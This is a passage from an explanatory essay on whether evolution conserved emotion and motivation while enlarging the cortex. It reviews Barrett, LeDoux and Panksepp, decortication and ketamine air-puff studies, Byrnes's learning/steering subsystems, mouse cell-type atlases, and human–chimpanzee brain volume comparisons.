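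Some evidence from children fits this account. Two-year-olds describe most emotions with a few words such as "happy" and "sad", which they apply to almost anything good or bad. They do not have the full adult set of emotion concepts until about age five. Still, a child could feel fear and anger as different states long before having separate concepts for them. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged in 2007 that their model had not yet been tested directly.

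Carroll Izard, a psychologist whose list of basic emotions differed from Panksepp's, had also criticised Barrett's 2006 article. Barrett and colleagues answered that he had cited individual studies in his favour and had not addressed most of the contrary evidence. Izard replied with *Emotion Feelings Stem from Evolution and Neurobiological Development, Not From Conceptual Acts*. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino took neither side. In *Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds* he argued that "fear" and "core affect" are both too broad to be natural kinds, and that researchers should split each into narrower categories. A rat's responses to a predator make this proposal attractive, because freezing at a distance and fighting at close quarters may each have a well-defined mechanism even if "fear" has none.

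### LeDoux: survival circuits without fear

LeDoux became known for studying how rats learn to freeze at a tone that comes before an electric shock. Other scientists took this work as the discovery of the brain's fear circuit, but from 2012 he argued that they should stop calling it that. He proposed that mammals, and many other animals, have survival circuits for defence, feeding, drinking, keeping warm and reproducing. When a rat hears the tone, a defensive survival circuit makes it freeze and prepares its body for danger, but this response doesn't show whether the rat feels afraid.

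LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown later argued that conscious emotion requires higher-order processing, which in people depends on the cortex. On their view, a state counts as an emotion only if it includes a representation of oneself as the one in danger. A 2017 commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that this probably restricts emotions to humans.

Ordinary experience supports the theory. A driver may brake and swerve before feeling anything, and only afterwards notice a pounding heart and become frightened. In the laboratory, people can react physically to threatening pictures they do not consciously see, without reporting fear. If people can react defensively without feeling afraid, a rat's defensive reaction is weak evidence that the rat feels afraid.

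LeDoux and Barrett both say that fear needs concepts or something close to them, but they disagree about what is inherited. LeDoux describes a specific, inherited defensive circuit, while the inherited part of Barrett's theory is mostly general.

Panksepp replied that the regions beneath the cortex matter more to emotion than the cortex does. Extensive damage to the middle of the brainstem and forebrain, from the periaqueductal grey up to the anterior cingulate, leaves patients mute, motionless and emotionally unresponsive. The sites where morphine is rewarding are also very deep in the brain. He allowed that the cortex probably adds something to emotion, but doubted that it generates the raw feeling.

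The argument from brain damage is weaker than it looks because, as Barrett and colleagues note, damage to the lower brain regions severely disrupts conscious life in general. The loss of fear may be just one part of that disruption. To show that these regions are enough for emotion, researchers would have to remove the cortex and test whether emotion remained.

### Animals and children without a cortex

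In the 1920s, the physiologists Walter Cannon and Philip Bard found that cats whose cortex they had removed would arch their backs, hiss, claw and lash their tails at a light touch. Bard then removed more and more of the forebrain, and the display survived until he took out the back part of the hypothalamus. So the cortex is not needed to produce an attack of rage, and seems normally to hold it back. But the cats aimed their attacks badly and calmed down almost as soon as the touching stopped. Cannon called the display "sham rage", which assumes that there was no feeling behind it, whereas Panksepp would have assumed from the same behaviour that there was.

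Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, watched pairs of these rats and found that their play looked essentially normal. It was also as vigorous as that of intact rats, as measured by an electronic platform that recorded movement. However, they pinned each other about half as often, and each pin was shorter.

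A separate study, *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, helps explain the drop in pinning. Rats without a cortex attacked their partners as often as intact rats did and were just as likely to defend themselves, whether or not the partner had a cortex. Their motivation to play therefore seems to have survived, but pinning again fell by half. A pin occurs only when the defending rat uses certain tactics, such as rolling onto its back, so a change in how the rats defended themselves could account for the drop.

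According to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*, rats do not need the cortex for the full range of play behaviour or for the usual rise and fall of play with age. But they do need the prefrontal cortex in particular to adjust their play to who their partner is and what it does.

Rats with almost no neocortex still feed, groom, swim, find their way around and fight, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, and rats that have lost more than 95% of it still mate. They often do these things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

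In humans, the nearest equivalent is hydranencephaly, a rare condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres but the brainstem is largely intact. In 1999, the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children born with little or no cortex who could tell familiar people from strangers and had preferences in music. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families of children with hydranencephaly. He reported in 2007 that the children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, fussed or arched their backs when they were not, and favoured particular people, toys and tunes. Merker concluded that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness.

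These children count against the view that a person without a cortex can have only reflexes, because they preferred some tunes to others and expressed pleasure in ways their families recognised. But the cases are few, some of the children had remnants of cortex, and none could describe a feeling. The children and the rats had also developed without a normal cortex from a very early age, so their remaining brain regions may have taken on functions they would not otherwise have. An adult who suddenly lost the whole cortex would be far worse off. Barrett and colleagues point out that cortical damage generally harms people more than it harms other mammals, except possibly other great apes.

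### What behaviour can show about feeling

Watching Cannon's cats more closely would not settle whether they were angry. Barrett accuses Jaak Panksepp of a "mental inference fallacy" in a note for her book *How Emotions Are Made*. She says he saw a growling dog or a chick calling for its mother and inferred the emotion a person would have in its place.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who rejects Panksepp's list for his own reasons, argues that a stimulus can directly trigger fixed actions such as fleeing without an emotional state. But an animal that learns an arbitrary action to get or stop something must have an internal state that represents the outcome as good or bad. By this standard, a rat that presses a lever to end a current is better evidence of emotion than a cat that hisses.

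Even lever pressing shows only that the rat values an outcome. LeDoux can still say that it does so unconsciously, and Barrett that it feels bad but not afraid. According to *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (2022), most researchers now accept that animals have emotions, meaning bodily and neural reactions that prepare them to act, and disagree mainly about feelings. Researchers who write that an animal shows "fear" should therefore specify whether they mean the reaction or the feeling, as *Bridging the Gap* recommends.

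### Puffs of air in people and mice

People can say what they feel, so an experiment that gives people and animals the same stimulus can at least connect a behaviour to a reported feeling in people. Kauvar, Richman, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* by blowing short puffs of air at one eye. Such puffs, which eye doctors use in examinations, are harmless but unpleasant, and mice dislike them too.

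Cameras recorded how far the eyelids closed. People and mice both blinked, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer than the blink required. Kauvar and colleagues measured the blink at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the puff and the later closure at 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. They called the blink reflexive and the later closure affective, meaning part of an emotional response.

To test this interpretation, they used ketamine, an anaesthetic that at lower doses makes people feel detached from their surroundings and emotions. Four volunteers received ketamine on one visit and salt water on another, in random order. On ketamine they still blinked, but the later closure shrank. They knew that the puffs were hitting them but mostly stopped minding. One volunteer described the puffs as "very unpleasant" after salt water, and one found them more entertaining than unpleasant after ketamine. The volunteers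 whose later closure shrank the most also reported the greatest change in how the puffs felt.

Five mice showed the same pattern. Ketamine reduced their later closure but spared the blink, as did phencyclidine (PCP), a drug with similar effects. A full anaesthetic abolished both responses. Diazepam and the opioid buprenorphine did not separate the two. When the mice received eight puffs in quick succession, the later closure grew with each puff and faded slowly after the last one. In a separate test, a series of puffs also made mice temporarily less interested in seeking rewards, so the effect extended beyond the eyelids.

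The sample was only four people, all of whom had taken ketamine at least twice before. They were not told which infusion they were getting, but they could probably guess, which may have influenced what they said about the puffs. Such expectations cannot explain the result in mice.

The team next recorded brain activity in patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. Fourteen patients completed a comparable version of the test. Kauvar and colleagues analysed the seven whose later closure was significantly reduced by ketamine and then recovered. Of the other seven, some hardly responded to ketamine, possibly because of their epilepsy medication, and some barely showed the later closure to begin with. Selecting patients this way makes sense for studying what happens in the brain when ketamine has its effect, but the recordings can't be used to estimate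 how common the effect is.

In these seven patients, the signal from a puff spread across the brain very quickly, followed by slower activity that lasted longer. This pattern did not appear when they blinked spontaneously or heard the machine fire a puff in another direction. Ketamine weakened the slower activity but not the fast signal. It changed responses in regions including the insula, the cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex, the hippocampus, the thalamus and part of the striatum.

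In mice, the team could record thousands of single neurons, over 13 sessions with 10 animals. Neurons in the periaqueductal grey tended to respond fast and briefly. Activity lasted longer in the frontal cortex, limbic regions and parts of the thalamus. Ketamine did not change how quickly activity rose, but it made the lasting activity fade sooner.

Kauvar and colleagues described this with a simple model. Each puff pushes the activity up towards a ceiling. Once the puff ends, the activity decays:

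x(t) = x₀e^(−t/τ)

Here x₀ is the level of activity when the puff ends, t is the time since then, and τ is a constant that sets how long the activity lasts. As an invented example, if τ is 10 seconds and the next puff comes after 3 seconds, about 74% of the activity remains and the second puff adds to it. If τ is only 1 second, about 5% remains, so the second puff has little to add to. The researchers could account for the effect of ketamine by changing τ alone. Models in which ketamine weakened the puff's input, or changed how fast the activity rose, fitted the data poorly. On this account, a mouse on ketamine registers every puff but does not get more and more annoyed.

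The similarity between people and mice is good evidence for conservation. The two species have evolved separately for many tens of millions of years, yet both respond to a puff in the same two stages, and the same drug removes the second stage but not the first.

The location of the second stage fits Panksepp's theory less well. He expected an emotional system to produce lingering arousal. Kauvar and colleagues found much of this arousal in the frontal cortex and thalamus, while the periaqueductal grey, which Panksepp included in most of his systems, responded only briefly. When they inhibited the part of the thalamus that passes touch signals from the eye to the cortex, the mice's later eye closure shrank relative to the blink.

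A defender of Panksepp could reply that Kauvar and colleagues did not remove the cortex, so they have not shown that the later response needs it. Their regional analysis of the human recordings left out the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, and they acknowledge that they did not record densely from the amygdala, so the lasting activity could depend on a region they missed. An air puff is also closer to pain than to any of Panksepp's seven emotions, and he classed pain as a sensory feeling. The results make it hard to argue that an emotional response in an intact mammal is purely subcortical, but they do not show that a mammal without a cortex has no emotional responses.

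Barrett's theory also fits these results. The volunteers reported that the puffs were unpleasant and made them jump. Those reports describe displeasure and arousal, the two components of core affect, and need not involve fear or anger. Ketamine also shortened the mice's lasting response to a neutral tone, so it probably interferes with persistent brain activity in general, including emotional responses. LeDoux could attribute everything that happened in the mice to a survival circuit and reserve the word "feeling" for the people.

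### Drives without agreement on feelings

The claim that evolution left motivation alone does not depend on who is right about whether emotions need the cortex. A mouse that brings its stray pups back to the nest has a drive to do so whether it feels tenderness, a vague discomfort or nothing. If people inherited that drive from an ancestor they share with mice, the drive is conserved, even if only people experience it as love.

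The three sides are much closer on drives. LeDoux's survival circuits are conserved drives under another name. Barrett and Lindquist, in *Corrections to Panksepp (2008)*, write that they never denied stimulating the brain makes animals approach or avoid things. They take this as evidence of general affect. Barrett and colleagues had already accepted that specific circuits produce the behaviour Panksepp attributed to CARE and LUST, and that researchers could identify circuits for the behaviour he attributed to FEAR, SEEKING and PANIC. They considered RAGE too mixed to be one category and thought nobody had worked out a circuit for PLAY, although the recordings from the periaqueductal grey of playing rats have since provided some of the evidence for one.

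Some of Barrett's objections also apply to drives, and these are the ones that matter for the claim about motivation. One comes from the neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein, who stimulated the hypothalamus of rats until they ate food pellets. The stimulation evidently had not made them hungry, because they refused the same pellets ground into a mash, which a hungry rat will eat. When Valenstein took the pellets away, some rats drank or gnawed wood, and they kept doing so after he put the pellets back.

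This is a problem for anyone who thinks each electrode site controls one drive. It is less of a problem for Panksepp, since his SEEKING system is a general urge to pursue things, which could be directed at pellets, water or wood. Electrodes are also imprecise, and activating only the AgRP neurons of the hypothalamus produces behaviour much closer to hunger.

Another objection is that even cats and rats may be wired differently. Damage to the periaqueductal grey stops cats from attacking when an experimenter stimulates the hypothalamus. In rats, according to Barrett and Lindquist, the same damage reduces such attacks only mildly and for a short time. Panksepp maintained that the brainstem regions for attack are essentially identical in every mammal studied. Both could be right, because two species can have the same regions but rely on them to different degrees. But this means that a drive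 may be conserved even if the wiring behind it is not.

The objection most relevant to humans concerns the connections between the cortex and the regions beneath it. In primates, including humans, parts of the prefrontal cortex send fibres directly to the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey. The human cortex also reaches the brainstem and spinal cord more extensively than a rat's does. Barrett and colleagues conclude that human behaviour depends more on the cortex, and that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor may work differently once the cortex has so much access to it. This is a reason to doubt that a human drive behaves as it would in a rat, although they do not show that any drive has disappeared or that a new one has arisen.

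### What the cortex adds to a drive

Panksepp largely agreed that the cortex changes what a drive does. He suggested that it might start, inhibit, interpret and regulate emotional responses. Experiments on animals without a cortex support regulation most clearly. Cannon's cats flew into a rage at a touch that an intact cat would have tolerated. Rats without a neocortex ate and fought, but often in the wrong place. According to *Toward a Neuroscientific Understanding of Play*, the amygdala, hypothalamus and striatum govern a rat's motivation to play, while the frontal cortex fine-tunes the play, for example to suit the partner's social status.

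The cortex also seems to keep a drive going after its cause has gone. Bard's cats calmed down when the touching stopped, whereas an intact cat may stay hostile for some time. Kauvar and colleagues found lasting activity in the frontal cortex after an air puff, though they did not establish that the frontal cortex sustains it. People who brood can stay angry for years at someone who has died.

The largest change is probably in what sets a drive off. Panksepp believed that the emotional systems have very few innate triggers. A rat is innately afraid of the smell of a cat, for example, but fears the sight of one only after a cat has threatened it. Simple learning of this kind does not require much cortex, since rats without a cortex can still associate a cue with a response. But a person can also become afraid of a word in a medical report, a fall in share prices or a punishment after death,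 none of which could frighten a rat. The defensive circuit might be nearly the same in rats and people, but they would still avoid very different things, and much of that difference would come from the cortex.

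## The view that evolution enlarged a learning system and specialised a steering system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which builds up knowledge during an animal's life, and a steering subsystem, which supplies innate reactions and rewards. He uses this division to explain how a word in a medical report can frighten a person, although no circuit beneath the cortex could have evolved to recognise it. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko use the same division to explain why some parts of the mouse brain contain far more types of neuron than others. If their explanation is right, evolution could enlarge the cortex by copying what was already there, but had to build drives more or less one at a time.

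### Byrnes's division of the brain

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, an essay last revised in January 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. The output of such a region is at first no more useful to the animal than random output, and it improves only with learning. The hippocampus is an easy example, because an animal has nothing to recall until it has stored some memories. Byrnes thinks the same is true of the whole cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few smaller regions, such as parts of the pallidum, the striatum's neighbour, do not learn from scratch and are useful from birth.

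The genome still specifies how the cortex learns, how quickly each part changes and how the parts connect, so the cortex isn't a blank slate. This view also allows for innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but has no instructions for singing. The bird would have to find the right song by trial and error, yet most people would call the result instinct.

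The steering subsystem can produce some behaviour on its own. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run away. The steering subsystem also sends reward signals to the learning subsystem. Adam Marblestone, in an essay for *Asterisk*, argues that these signals are why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, even though both have much the same kind of cortex. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes in machine learning. The chess program AlphaZero developed all its strategies from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

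The hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist or a reputation, so it is not obvious how it could make someone ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. Byrnes suggests that the brain contains many circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that each learn to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem. Each starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem, and the inputs that don't improve its prediction lose their influence. Eventually the thought of the mistake is enough to set off the reaction. A person could therefore acquire a new fear without a new fear circuit. Marblestone favours the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

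Some of the evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex has to learn everything, any useful behaviour at birth must come from other parts of the brain. Byrnes cites researchers who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. Rats without a cortex still play, feed and mate, which also fits this view.

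It is hard to establish what a newborn can do, though. Researchers have argued for decades about whether babies who stick out their tongues at an adult are imitating, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it. By three months a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn, so an ability seen at that age may not have been present at birth.

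### Most cell types are outside the cortex

In 2023, several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain and reported that most of the variety of neurons was outside the cortex. Neuroscientists had once expected to find the greatest variety in the cortex. Richard Masland, who had studied the many cell types of the retina, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 cell types.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured gene activity in about 7 million cells and sorted the 4 million with the best data into 5,322 clusters of similar cells, 98% of them neuronal. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain had the most clusters. The cortex and closely related regions, such as the hippocampus, have 4 to 15 times the volume of the brain's other major structures but only a moderate number of clusters.

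| Group of neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory: cortex, hippocampus, olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory: the same areas, plus striatum and pallidum | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory: thalamus and a small neighbouring region | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine: midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory: midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

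Some clusters appear in both the second and third rows because neurons at the front of the hypothalamus closely resemble some in the pallidum and amygdala.

Chen and Macosko had worked on another of the atlases, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023). The team analysed the nuclei of 4.4 million cells from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and found 4,998 clusters. For each structure, they counted the clusters needed to account for 95% of the cells they could map. The midbrain needed the most, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem. The periaqueductal grey, which is central to Panksepp's theory, was one of the most varied structures.

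Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, mapped the positions of about 10 million cells. They used the same classification as Yao and colleagues, so their count is not independent.

### Two scaling relations

Chen and Macosko compare the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of cell types there. They describe the relation as a power law, the same kind of formula as in allometry:

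T = cN^β

Here T is the number of cell types in a region, N is its number of neurons, c is a constant, and β determines how fast types increase with neurons. In the learning regions β is well below 1, so a region with many more neurons has only a few more types. In the steering regions β is above 1, so types increase faster than neurons.

Their text gives the direction of the two relations but not fitted values, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a learning region and a steering region each have 1 million neurons of 100 types, or 10,000 neurons per type, and β is 0.2 for learning regions and 1.2 for steering regions. At 10 million neurons, the learning region would have about 158 types with about 63,000 neurons each, and the steering region would have about 1,585 types with about 6,300 each.

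Chen and Macosko attribute the difference to what the regions do. The cortex runs general-purpose learning algorithms, and whether a patch of it processes faces or music depends mostly on its inputs. Adding copies of the same units therefore increases what an animal can learn and store, much as adding parameters improves an artificial neural network.

They compare the steering subsystem to business logic, the code for specific rules such as those in a tax system. Even swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order, at a moment when food will not enter the airway. In a *Book review* about the hypothalamus, Byrnes gives the example of an animal close to starvation, which should feel hungrier, tolerate more pain, find food more rewarding and lose interest in sex. Each of these rules needs its own inputs and outputs, so adding more cells of an existing type would not create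 a new rule.

### Why a cortex could grow quickly

Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells that divide in the embryo. If every progenitor divided once more before producing neurons, the cortex would have twice as many neurons, and two extra rounds would give it four times as many. A fairly small genetic change could have this effect. Chen and Macosko cite a study of ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans that makes certain progenitors multiply. They describe the process as "printing" more copies of one template, and use it to explain how the human cortex could have outgrown the chimpanzee's in only about 6 million years.

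Evolution can also adjust the template without adding new types of neuron. Progenitor cells in different species produce the types in different proportions, which may suit a region to a particular kind of learning.

A new drive is harder to make this way, because the genome has to specify cells that detect some condition and connect them to a suitable response or reward. An innate rule spares the animal from learning by trial and error, which may be slow or fatal. Chen and Macosko think selection continues to favour new cell types in the steering subsystem for this reason. They therefore expect the cortex to expand quickly when conditions favour it, and drives to change more slowly as cell types appear or become more specialised.

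### Differences from MacLean and Panksepp

Chen and Macosko divide the brain by how its regions compute, not by when they evolved, which distinguishes their view from a two-part version of the triune brain. The common ancestor of all vertebrates already had a hypothalamus and a pallium, the part of the brain that includes the cortex in mammals. Even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. The division also splits MacLean's limbic system, since Byrnes groups the hippocampus and amygdala with the neocortex.

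Chen and Macosko count compassion, social bonding and curiosity as innate drives of the steering subsystem, so the division between learning and steering does not separate higher motives from animal urges. Panksepp would have agreed with much of this, since he placed CARE and SEEKING mainly beneath the cortex. But he limited his list to seven systems, while Chen and Macosko's much longer list includes hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, loneliness and embarrassment.

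Chen and Macosko disagree with Panksepp about embarrassment. Panksepp classed the related feeling of shame as a tertiary emotion, but Chen and Macosko think the steering subsystem can produce such feelings. They cite the single patient who felt shame during stimulation of the hypothalamus.

Byrnes also disagrees with Panksepp about the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens. Panksepp treats them as core sites of his emotional systems, but Byrnes assigns them to the learning subsystem, so in his view what they contribute to FEAR, RAGE or SEEKING is learned.

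### What counts as a cell type

The two independent atlases agree closely on the total number of clusters, but less well on how many use particular neurotransmitters. Langlieb and colleagues found 102 clusters of neurons that use acetylcholine and 13 that use dopamine, while Yao and colleagues found 48 and 67, respectively. Langlieb and colleagues kept splitting groups of cells until they could no longer tell them apart by at least three marker genes, and a stricter rule would have given fewer clusters. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some of their clusters may not be true cell types.

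Neuron counts from different projects can be misleading when compared. According to Columbia University's *Researchers at Columbia’s Naomi Berrie Diabetes Center Illuminate the Complexity*, a team there identified up to 369 subtypes of neuron in the human hypothalamus. Yao and colleagues identified 1,404 clusters in the mouse hypothalamus and part of the amygdala. The teams sampled different numbers of cells, covered different areas and sorted the cells in different ways, so the higher mouse count doesn't mean that mice have more drives than people.

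The contrast between brain regions narrows but remains under a coarser classification. In the atlas by Yao and colleagues, the midbrain and hindbrain group that includes excitatory neurons has 2.8 times as many clusters as the excitatory group from the cortex and related regions, and 2.2 times as many subclasses, the coarser category. The regions with fewer types are the larger ones. Missing cells probably don't explain the difference, because the large neurons that the team was most likely to lose during preparation included many from the midbrain and hindbrain.

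Chen and Macosko call the steering types "highly discrete", but it is unclear whether the types are that distinct. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain differ from each other by fewer genes than clusters in the cortex do. A small difference in gene activity can still matter a great deal. For example, only one or a few clusters strongly express the gene that marks the AgRP neurons.

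A single cortical area contains more cell-type clusters than many nuclei of the hypothalamus or brainstem, so the unit that evolution copied was already complicated. The cortex has few cell types for its size because neighbouring areas share them. Cortical areas also differ in wiring, thickness and number of layers. Byrnes argues that these are variations on one algorithm, because three-layered and six-layered cortex blend into each other through intermediate forms. Two unrelated algorithms would be unlikely to have a working version at every step between them.

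Cell types don't always divide between the two systems as the theory predicts. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem, but Yao and colleagues grouped part of it with the hypothalamus. Chen and Macosko list the thalamus among the regions with the greatest cell-type diversity, while Yao and colleagues found comparatively few clusters there. The low number fits Byrnes's version better, since he thinks the thalamus mainly works with the cortex in learning.

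### Regions of one brain are not species

The scaling relations describe different regions of the mouse brain, so they do not show what happened when one lineage evolved a larger cortex or hypothalamus than another. To test that, researchers would have to use the same method to count the types in the same region across many species.

The relations also depend on where anatomists draw the boundaries. If two hypothalamic nuclei are the same size and share no cell types, treating them as one region doubles both the neurons and the types, as β = 1 predicts. Combining two equally large cortical areas with the same types doubles the neurons but leaves the number of types unchanged, as if β were 0. Much of the contrast may therefore arise because steering types tend to be confined to one place while learning types are widespread. Only a value clearly above 1 would show that larger steering regions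 are unusually rich in types.

Chen and Macosko write that learning structures have kept similar numbers of cell types during evolution. But in the comparison of lizard and mouse neurons, most brain areas had types specific to one lineage, so the number may have stayed similar while some of the types changed.

Yao and colleagues interpret the same pattern in almost the opposite way. They suggest that the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are under tight evolutionary constraint because they keep the animal alive, and that their many cell types have not changed much. They think the cell types of the cortex and other upper regions expanded and diversified faster. This interpretation is closer to the idea that evolution left motivation alone, but it doesn't fit the claim that the cortex grew only by repeating old parts. An atlas of one species can't show which interpretation is right.

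### Changing a drive without a new cell type

The steering subsystem can also change during an animal's life. Byrnes describes a circuit in the hypothalamus that makes mice more aggressive if they keep winning fights, and one in rats that increases their appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. *Sensory input, sex and function shape hypothalamic cell type development* (2025) reports that the sense that detects other animals' chemical signals strongly affects when cells in the preoptic area mature.

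Byrnes does not regard this as learning from scratch. The aggression circuit works like a counter of victories and may have only one adjustable value, whereas the cortex has an enormous number. Adding more counters would not help a mouse understand anything new. Chen and Macosko similarly compare changes at puberty, or with body fat and social rank, to updating the variables in a program whose rules stay the same.

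This defence creates a problem for the idea that drives evolve slowly. If experience can turn a drive up or down by changing one value, a mutation might do the same. Hibernating ground squirrels lose their appetite every winter without any new type of neuron. New cell types may evolve slowly, but they aren't the only way to change what an animal pursues.

Chen and Macosko cite caribou migration as an example of a drive that has failed to keep up. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier but the caribou migrate on the old schedule. However, evolution has had very little time to act on any trait during the recent warming, so the example does not show that drives change more slowly than the cortex.

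Chen and Macosko think that the steering subsystem has kept evolving. They write that new cell types have continued to appear in recent evolutionary time, even in highly conserved regions such as the midbrain. They cite *Single-cell genomic profiling of human dopamine neurons* (Kamath, Abdulraouf and colleagues, 2022), which found ten populations of dopamine neurons in one part of the human midbrain. A new type of dopamine neuron could well alter motivation.

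## How much more the human cortex grew than the regions beneath it

The human cortex grew more than the regions beneath it, as we would expect if evolution can enlarge the cortex by copying what is already there. Cortical grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies of neurons, is almost four times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The subcortical regions that researchers have measured are roughly one and a half to three times as large. Good measurements are hard to find for the hypothalamus, which matters most to the claim about motivation.

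### The cortex

Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured the cortex in MRI scans of 60 people, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. They compared the prefrontal cortex with the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and the primary motor cortex, which sends out commands for movement. These are their average volumes in cubic centimetres, with the prefrontal cortex narrowly defined:

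| Region | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human | Chimpanzee ÷ macaque | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cortical grey matter | 34.4 | 134 | 512 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Prefrontal cortex | 4.4 | 23.2 | 105 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Primary visual cortex | 3.3 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Primary motor cortex | 1.4 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The human prefrontal cortex is 4.5 times the size of the chimpanzee's, but about 80% of that difference would exist if every part of the cortex had grown by the same factor. Prefrontal cortex makes up about 17% of the chimpanzee's cortical grey matter. At the same share, a human would have about 89 cm³ of it, compared with the actual 105 cm³.

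The cortex grew mostly in area. Its surface is about three times as large in humans as in chimpanzees (1,843 against 599 cm²), but on average it is only slightly thicker (2.7 against 2.6 mm). This fits Chen and Macosko's idea that evolution "printed" more copies of the same units.

Which cortical regions grew most can depend on which species are compared. The motor cortex, for example, is almost six times as large in chimpanzees as in macaques, but only 1.4 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. Donahue and colleagues suggest that macaques need little motor cortex because they have small bodies and little muscle.

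### The regions beneath

Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees*, compared the average brain scan of 216 chimpanzees with that of five people. The whole human brain was 3.71 times as large as the chimpanzee's, but the striatum, the thalamus and the globus pallidus, which passes on signals from the striatum, were only 1.52 to 2.13 times as large.

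The two main parts of the striatum grew by different amounts. The caudate, which forms circuits with the prefrontal cortex, was 2.34 times as large in humans, and the putamen, traditionally associated with moving the limbs and trunk, was 1.76 times as large. So the part that works most closely with the expanded cortex grew more. Similarly, the lizard and mouse thalamus diverged most where it connects to other regions that had diverged.

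Blostein and colleagues also asked whether the parts of these regions that expanded most have more to do with thinking, and the least changed parts more to do with emotion. They used scans of up to 950 young adults who had completed tests and questionnaires, which yielded 30 measures of behaviour. They then used a statistical method to search for patterns of brain shape that varied together with patterns of behaviour from person to person.

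One pattern was associated mainly with reasoning and language scores and accounted for 64% of the covariance between surface area and behaviour, which measures how much the two vary together. Another was associated mainly with negative emotions, especially anger, and accounted for 7%. The 64% figure does not mean that these brain regions explain 64% of the differences in people's intelligence.

The cognitive pattern was stronger in the parts of the striatum that had expanded in humans (r = 0.26). The emotional pattern was stronger in the parts of the thalamus and globus pallidus that had changed least (r = −0.40 and −0.13 with expansion, respectively). Blostein and colleagues conclude that evolution expanded the regions tied to higher cognition and conserved those tied to emotion.

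The evidence for this is fairly weak. The correlations are modest, and the cognitive pattern partly reflects overall brain size. When the team measured how far the surface of the striatum bulged instead of its area, the expanded parts correlated with all the behavioural patterns, including the mainly emotional ones. In the thalamus, some nuclei in emotional circuits appeared to have expanded. We cannot tell from a link between anger and thalamus shape in living people whether human anger works as it did in an ancestor.

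None of the regions in that study is a core drive region like the hypothalamus or the periaqueductal grey. Amano, Tanabe and Ogihara (2025), in *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, come closer, because they measured the brainstem, and the hippocampus and amygdala together. They used existing scans of ten people, ten chimpanzees and ten Japanese macaques. The volumes are again in cubic centimetres, with the left and right sides added together:

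| Region | Macaque | Chimpanzee | Human | Human ÷ chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 80.2 | 351.2 | 1,245.5 | 3.5 |
| Frontal lobe without its motor and orbital parts | 4.8 | 27.7 | 141.2 | 5.1 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 2.4 | 9.7 | 28.9 | 3.0 |
| Cerebellum | 4.7 | 33.1 | 112.7 | 3.4 |
| Basal ganglia | 5.0 | 11.1 | 30.4 | 2.7 |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | 1.8 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 2.7 |
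| Brainstem | 6.6 | 19.9 | 48.4 | 2.4 |

These ratios are approximate. Amano and colleagues found that the basal ganglia are 2.7 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, while Blostein and colleagues found that the striatum is about twice as large and that the globus pallidus grew even less. Both teams used scans from the same American collection of chimpanzee brains, so the difference probably comes from how they drew the regions' boundaries and which people they compared the chimpanzees with.

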